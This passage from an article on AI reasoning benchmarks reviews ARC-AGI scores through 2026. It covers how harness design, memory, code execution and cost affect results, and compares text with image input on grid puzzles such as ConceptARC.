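|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24.03% |
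| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The scores are not all directly comparable, because contest entries run on limited hardware and face a different private set from the commercial models.

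ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, but for most of that time it hardly separated language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The test was more useful for comparing systems built for the contests. The best of these in 2024 used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test to suit the new tasks.

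Then o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, scored close to the maximum. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training tasks. In March 2026, the test still separated reasoning models from the best non-reasoning models, which did poorly. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and instead uses it to test whether a model that gets the answer right can apply the same rule to closely related cases.

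ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but needed longer chains of reasoning. The top five entries in that year's contest scored 24.0%, 16.5%, 12.6%, 6.7% and 6.5%, according to ARC Prize, so the test separated the leaders but not fourth place from fifth. Systems that cost more to run scored far higher. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, at just under $8 per task, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The winning contest entry cost $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

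A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams in total passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and confirms that it came from hidden tasks.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays games without instructions. It sees a grid, chooses from a few keys or clicks on a cell, and has to discover what its actions do and how to win. The games therefore test exploration and planning as well as induction. If a model completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for that level is:

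(h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Scores are capped for models that use fewer actions than people, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

At the launch in March 2026, the four models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Completing the first level of a five-level game at the human baseline adds about 0.12 percentage points to an average over the 55 games. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was therefore equivalent to completing three or four opening levels. According to Karten's *Continual Harness*, the best official score was still only 1.5% by the end of June. A month later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

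A test can stay unsolved for much longer than it separates models. ARC-AGI-3 was at first too hard for every model, but scores were nearly perfect about six months later. It separated the best models well for only part of that time, and whether it still does depends on the harness.

### What a model may remember

A harness is the software around a model during a test. At launch, the Foundation used the same simple harness and short prompt for every model, with no added tools, because it wanted to measure the models rather than the ingenuity of people who build software for one benchmark. It also released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean.

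In July 2026, OpenAI reported that this harness was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 grids at once.

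OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the model's private reasoning between moves and summarising old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI was testing its own model and didn't report the effect of each setting separately. But the settings were not specific to ARC, unlike software written to win particular games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided testers clearly report them and the cost.

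The Foundation now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Adapter |
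|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum effort, the same model playing the same games gained 36 points from better memory alone. With the Standard harness, a model can infer a rule on one move and forget it a few moves later because it didn't write it down. A low score may therefore reflect poor note-taking rather than poor induction. This may be why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, since a model that does all its thinking in its visible reply has more of that thinking available on later moves.

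ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and that a future general AI should be able to cope with it. Both arguments are reasonable, but the adapter is closer to the conditions for people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The harness also determines whether the test separates models. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%, according to Faisal. With a provider adapter, Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%, so the gap between those two shrank from 20.5 points to 2.5. Taking away a model's memory can separate models again on a test that has become too easy, but the scores then partly measure how well each model works without memory.

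### Solving a grid by writing a program

Some harnesses also let models run code. Programs have been solving ARC tasks since the 2020 contest, whose winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models can write the candidate programs instead. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of programs per task, which solved 43.0% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks for $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Six months later, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% for $2,900 by repeatedly selecting and revising the best programs.

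For the made-up task, a program could start at the edges of the grid, mark every black cell it can reach through other black cells, and turn the remaining black cells red. The harness runs the program on the demonstrations. If any output differs from the "after" grid, the harness returns the difference to the model, which tries again. If all the outputs match, the harness runs the program on the new case to produce the answer.

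A program for the rule about green cells above and below would also match the demonstrations but fail on the new case. Comparing several independent attempts can help catch such errors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test programs separately, and then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, running on four graphics processors without internet access.

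Programs are even more useful in games, because a model can test its rule by acting. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around this idea. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which properties of those objects to track. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The model checks this program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan the next moves. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

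GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. The score is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They also tested only public games, where people can tune a harness to the tasks. Even so, many teams have now had similar success. NVIDIA reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%.

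Models can write these tools without detailed guidance. In a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Tufa Labs found that giving their model hand-made tools lowered its score.

As with SolverLearner, the computer applies the model's rule for it, so the score reflects induction and programming more than deduction.

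A decent ARC score doesn't require a language model. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that fit the demonstrations, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. These systems are cheap, but they were built for a narrow purpose, so the same score means something different for them than for a general model with no special preparation.

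### Cost and actions near the ceiling

Systems with almost perfect scores can still differ a lot in cost. These three agents, all from July 2026, played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The developers reported the scores and costs themselves.

| Agent | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |

The scores are within a point of each other, but Tycho cost more than seven times as much as baseline1. Comparing token counts instead removes the effect of companies' different prices. PRO-LONG, the harness in which Astra wrote its maze programs, keeps the game's history in a log and retrieves only what the model needs. According to Strands Agents, PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores.

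The amount of computing power a system uses can also help explain a high score. The second o3-preview result on ARC-AGI-1 took 172 times as much computing power as the first and scored 12 points higher. ARC Prize found that reasoning systems typically become more accurate but much less efficient as developers add sampling and checking. The contests control for this by limiting the budget, at one point to $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. When scores reach the ceiling, a test designer could lower the budget limit instead of writing new items, although scores would then depend on efficient engineering as well as induction.

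More reasoning does not always cost more. With the adapter, Astra's most expensive run used no reasoning, perhaps because it needed more moves. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, roughly twenty times what the Foundation paid a human tester who completed one (about $13 for the attempt, plus $5 for finishing).

The number of actions is closer to what a rule-inference test should measure, because it shows how much evidence a solver needed. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The official score is capped, so it leaves out most of this advantage. Two models could both score 100% even if one needed half as many actions, so an author should report the raw action counts too.

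But the count combines the actions a model takes to find the rules with those it takes to use them, and it leaves out thinking and tool use. If an agent tries a thousand moves in its own simulation of the game, none of them count. ARC Prize also observed that the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If so, recording the number of actions, and not just which levels a model completed, adds less information than the designers expected.

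Other researchers can examine this only for the 25 public games. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation publishes only overall scores for the private games, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from comparing models game by game.

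## Giving the same puzzle as text and as a picture

The main comparison between text input (rows of numbers) and image input uses ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. Its puzzles are simpler than ARC's, and each tests one of 16 basic concepts, such as counting or the difference between inside and outside. There are ten puzzles per concept and three new cases per puzzle, for a total of 480 grids to solve.

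In an early comparison, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Mitchell and colleagues found that GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, did substantially worse than the text-only GPT-4. The text-only model solved about 33% of the 480 cases with up to three attempts at each, while people solved 91%, according to TechTalks' *Can GPT-4 and GPT-4V perform abstract reasoning like humans?* (2023).

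### Reasoning models on ConceptARC

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with reasoning models. Each model had one attempt at each case, and an output grid counted as correct only if it matched the solution exactly. The table shows the results at medium reasoning effort, with and without access to Python.

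| Model | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 8.1% | 77.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |

People saw the puzzles as pictures and solved 73% on their first attempt. When o3 received the puzzles as numbers, it did slightly better than people, but it solved almost none of them as pictures.

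Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its text score from 68.3% to 77.1%, but its image score went from 6.5% to 5.6%. Access to Python helped much more with images, probably because it let o3 use image-processing libraries, as Beger and colleagues suggest. A program can read the exact colour of a pixel, so the 29.2% image score with Python partly measures how well o3 can write code that turns the picture back into numbers.

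### What the pictures did to the spread

Without Python, the four models' scores spanned 17 points on text but only 4 on images. With 480 cases, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3 points on text and 1.5 on images. By that measure, the text version reliably separates four of the six possible pairs of models. The image version separates only one, o4-mini and Gemini. (This is a rough calculation, because three cases share each rule and a model that misses the rule will tend to fail all three.)

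Weaker models did even worse on the image version. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B and Llama 4 Scout scored 14.6%, 9.2% and 6.7% on text, and all three scored zero on images.

Part of the spread in text scores came from formatting. Claude often put brackets around its rows or separated them with commas, which the marking rules didn't allow. When the researchers accepted these answers, Claude's text score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% and it overtook Gemini. The spread fell from 17 points to 11, and the text version then separated three pairs of models instead of four. The image scores didn't change.

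With Python, the image scores spanned 23 points, about as much as the text scores, but they fell into two groups. OpenAI's two models scored 25% or more, and the other two scored below 7%. This gap may reflect how well each company's models work with image-processing tools more than how well they do induction.

The puzzles and rules were the same in both formats, but switching from text to pictures lowered every score towards zero. This made the test worse at telling these models apart.

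### Right rule, wrong grid

Beger and colleagues also had the models state their rules, which let them check whether the low image scores reflected poor induction. For o3, Claude and Gemini, they sorted the rules by hand as the intended rule, a different rule that fits the demonstrations, or a wrong rule. The next table covers the runs with Python. Its figures for intended rules on text combine the researchers' separate results for correct and incorrect grids.

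| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, and Gemini did so four times as often. If we count intended rules instead of correct grids, the gap between text and images shrinks from 46 points to 17 for o3 and from 55 to 23 for Gemini. Claude's gap shrinks only from 48 to 43, so it usually failed to find the rule from images.

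When given the puzzles as text, o3 produced the correct grid 21 percentage points more often than Claude, but the two models found the intended rule equally often.

A model can infer the rule and still fail, because exact-match scoring requires every cell to be right. If a model gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get a whole 10×10 grid right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 95% per cell, that falls to about 0.6%.

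The results for individual concepts fit this explanation. In the counting puzzles, the answer is often a single short row or column, and o3 with Python scored 53% on images, not far below people's 61%. In the "clean up" puzzles, the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, and o3 scored 23% against people's 89%. o3 also did worse with large answers on text, scoring 80% on counting and 47% on cleaning up.

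The researchers also looked for signs that a model had misread the picture, such as a grid of the wrong size, a misplaced object or one colour mistaken for another. They found such errors in 49% of o3's answers on images, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

### What the digits give away

On text, accuracy can instead overstate how well a model reasons, because the model can get the right grid with the wrong rule. With Python, about 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 32% without Python and about 7% for people.

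Some of the unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours. For example, the intended rule might be "delete the upper of the two lines". In one demonstration, a magenta line (6) is above a red one (2), and in the other, a light blue line (8) is above a green one (3). A model reading digits could infer the rule "delete the line with the larger number", which would hardly occur to someone looking at colours. Both rules give the right answer if the new case has magenta above green, but the number rule deletes the wrong line if green is above magenta.

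o3 did something very similar in one of the "above and below" puzzles. The intended rule was about a cell that was out of place, but o3's rule started by finding "the largest non-zero colour in the grid". The out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations.

Other shortcuts did not involve the digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the pile by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. This gave the right answer, but the method would fail on a slightly different pile.

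The comparison with people has some weaknesses. People saw pictures, so they couldn't use the digit shortcuts, and nobody has tested whether they would if they had to read digits. The researchers also couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Leaving those out raises the human figure from 7% to 9%, which is still far below o3's.

It is also debatable whether every unintended rule is a shortcut. The researchers classified one of Gemini's rules as unintended because it identified the outside of a shape by checking which black cells connected to the edge of the grid. But that is a reasonable definition of "outside", and a programmer would probably write it the same way. Four annotators who classified the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time, so the categories are fairly consistent, but the unintended group could still include some good rules.

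The team replaced each digit in the public ARC tasks with a symbol, such as @ for 3, to test whether models had come to depend on the digits. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the usual digits because it was trained on ARC tasks.

That is plausible, but as with the respelled olympiad puzzles, unfamiliar symbols might make a grid harder to read even for a model that has never seen ARC. A cleaner test would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. The model would still read familiar characters, but it couldn't rely on remembering that 3 means green, and a shortcut based on larger numbers would work in some versions of a puzzle and fail in others.

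### Describing each picture first

If models fail on picture puzzles because they misread the pictures, they should do better with help reading them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* by splitting the task into two stages. First, a model describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so it can't compare them to find the rule. Then a model gets all the pictures and descriptions together and tries to solve the puzzle.

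They used three sets of puzzles:

- Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours.
- Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of line drawings, one that shares a concept and one that lacks it. The model has to say which group a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows which combinations of objects make a board light up. The model has to predict whether a new combination will light it, or say that the examples don't settle the question.

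| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the score rose to 82.5% when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, did the reasoning. GPT-4o scored 93% on its own.

The researchers then read the models' working for a sample of puzzles and classified each failure as an error of perception or reasoning. The table adds together their counts for the demonstrations and the new case.

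| Puzzles (number sampled) | Pictures only: perception | Pictures only: reasoning | With descriptions: perception | With descriptions: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50) | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (50) | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| Total | 103 | 17 | 62 | 34 |

When models saw only the pictures, perception accounted for 103 of the 120 failures. But Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a model that misread a demonstration counts only as a perception failure, even if it would have failed to find the rule anyway. With the descriptions, perception failures fell by 41 and reasoning failures rose by 17, so a good part of the failures attributed to perception also involved poor reasoning.

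### Does the description only help the model to see?

Wang and colleagues go too far in arguing that any improvement from a model's own descriptions must come from better perception. Their reason is that describing pictures one at a time doesn't make the rule easier to infer, but writing the descriptions also gives the model more computation before it attempts the puzzle. A fair control would have the model write an equally long text that doesn't describe the picture. The o3 results on ConceptARC are some evidence against the computation explanation, since extra reasoning didn't improve its image score. But GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 don't reason at length by default, so they may have benefited more from the extra computation.

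The instructions for the first stage also give the model a hint, because they tell it to pay attention to things that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. The rules are about these same things, so the instructions narrow the range of possible rules as well as improving the model's view of the picture.

Neither objection explains the jump from 34.5% to 82.5% on ACRE. Both setups had two stages, and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning in both, so the difference must come from the descriptions. This is the study's best evidence that perception was the main obstacle, at least on ACRE. It may not carry over to grids, because ACRE is easy once every object has a clear and consistent name. The researchers didn't try swapping the descriptions on Mini-ARC, where GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the puzzles with its own descriptions.

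ConceptARC gives another way to check. The text version tells the model the colour of every cell, so it can't misread one in the way it might misread a picture. This raised o3's score from 5.6% to 77.1%, but GPT-4o's only from zero to 14.6%. Perception was probably the main obstacle for o3. GPT-4o had trouble seeing the grid, but would have failed most of the puzzles anyway. (Rows of digits still make vertical shapes hard to notice.)

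GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were already old when the paper came out, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with a new model.

### Which cells a model can see

Models seem to misread text and images in different ways. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, encoded grids from five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in four text formats and five image formats, then asked models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the grids' contents. The models located isolated cells more precisely from well-structured text but recognized two-dimensional shapes better from images.

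Small formatting choices affected results with both text and images. In one puzzle, the model located all five isolated cells when the digits in a row were separated by spaces, but placed one of them a column too far to the right when the spaces were removed. With images, results depended on resolution, which the researchers connect to the way vision models divide a picture into square patches. If the patches don't line up with the cells, one patch can contain pieces of several cells.

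Giving the model both formats raised the similarity score for its output grids by about 0.20 over text alone, perhaps because it could check positions in the text against shapes in the image. However, the test used only five puzzles, and the images had coordinates such as "B2" printed inside the coloured cells, so the model could partly locate cells by reading these labels.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) shows that printed characters can make a big difference to how well models read a grid from an image, even when the task involves no rule. Three models had to copy fifteen 15×15 grids of filled and empty cells from images. The cells were characters in one version (# for filled and a dot for empty) and black and white squares in the other. The scores below are F1 scores for the filled cells, which are high only if a model finds most of the filled cells and rarely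 reports one that isn't there.

| Model | Characters | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 63% | 29% |

On squares, the models got between 66% and 73% of all cells right. About 60 of the 225 cells were filled on average, so marking every cell empty would have scored about 73%.

Printing a 0 or 1 inside each square raised the F1 scores of Claude and Gemini to 80% and 86% on the three grids Levental tried, but ChatGPT reached only 51%. Adding gridlines hardly helped Claude, the only model tested with them. The study used the companies' chat websites and ran each condition once, and Gemini did worse in a second run, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gaps are large and appear in all three models. A model that can't copy a grid of squares is unlikely to infer a rule from one and draw the result.

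The pictures contain enough information to solve the puzzles. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues used a vision network instead of a language model. The network treats each puzzle as turning one image into another and uses test-time training. Wang and colleagues report that this approach brought large gains on ARC. The difficulty with pictures therefore seems to lie in how general-purpose models process images.

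### Have newer models closed the gap?

On interactive games, the gap seems to have closed, at least for some models with the right harness. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the public ARC-AGI-3 games as images and added features to the harness one at a time:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official result, with grids as numbers | 13.3% |
| Official harness, with images | 47.3% |
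| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation | 65.8% |
| Written notes | 70.1% |
| Stored images that the model can revisit and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0% |

The jump from 13.3% to 47.3% with pictures compares two runs that accessed the model through different software, and Han and colleagues warn that the official result is only an external reference. Pictures also take up much less memory. Seven frames of a game use about 28,000 tokens as numbers and about 2,200 as images, so a harness that deletes old messages when it runs out of room can keep more of the game as images. OpenAI had already raised the same model's score on number grids to 38.3% by improving its memory. Much of the jump could therefore come from remembering more of the game rather than seeing it better.

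A fairer comparison used the complete harness and changed only the format. The scores were about the same, though the model needed slightly more actions with numbers than with images, and more than twice as many tokens (71.9 million per game, compared with 30.7 million). But both scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference between the formats to show.

The 94.1% figure is more informative because the model could enlarge parts of an image at that stage but couldn't look up colour values, so it must have seen the grids fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that the games may have been in the training data, since they were public before the models came out.

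Mistakes also matter less in games than in static puzzles. A player only has to choose the next action, and if it has misread the board, the result may reveal the mistake. On ConceptARC, a model has to produce a whole grid at once and gets no credit if any cell is wrong. Beger and colleagues compared the text and picture formats only on models from 2025 and earlier, so the 71-point gap they found for o3 may be much smaller for the best models of late 2026.

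Other tests from 2026 suggest that models still have trouble with pictures, some much more than others. In *VISTA*, GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines from the BabyVision benchmark. It got 41% right from the image alone and 63% when it could enlarge parts of the image and read pixel values, while people got about 92%. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark, gives models ordinary written questions as pictures of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower on these than on plain text, while GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower.

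Pictures can also help. In *ARCANA* (2026), an analogy benchmark, Gemini solved none of the puzzles in an "electric clock" category from text alone and all of them when it also had images. Images lowered scores in other categories. There was no consistent pattern across Gemini and GPT, and some of the changes may be due to chance.

A test designer using pictures therefore can't assume that even a recent model reads them accurately. A simple check is to ask each model to copy a few of the grids before it solves any puzzles. If a model can't copy them, its puzzle score will be a poor measure of induction, and the designer should give it the grids as text or grade the rules it states as well as the grids it produces.
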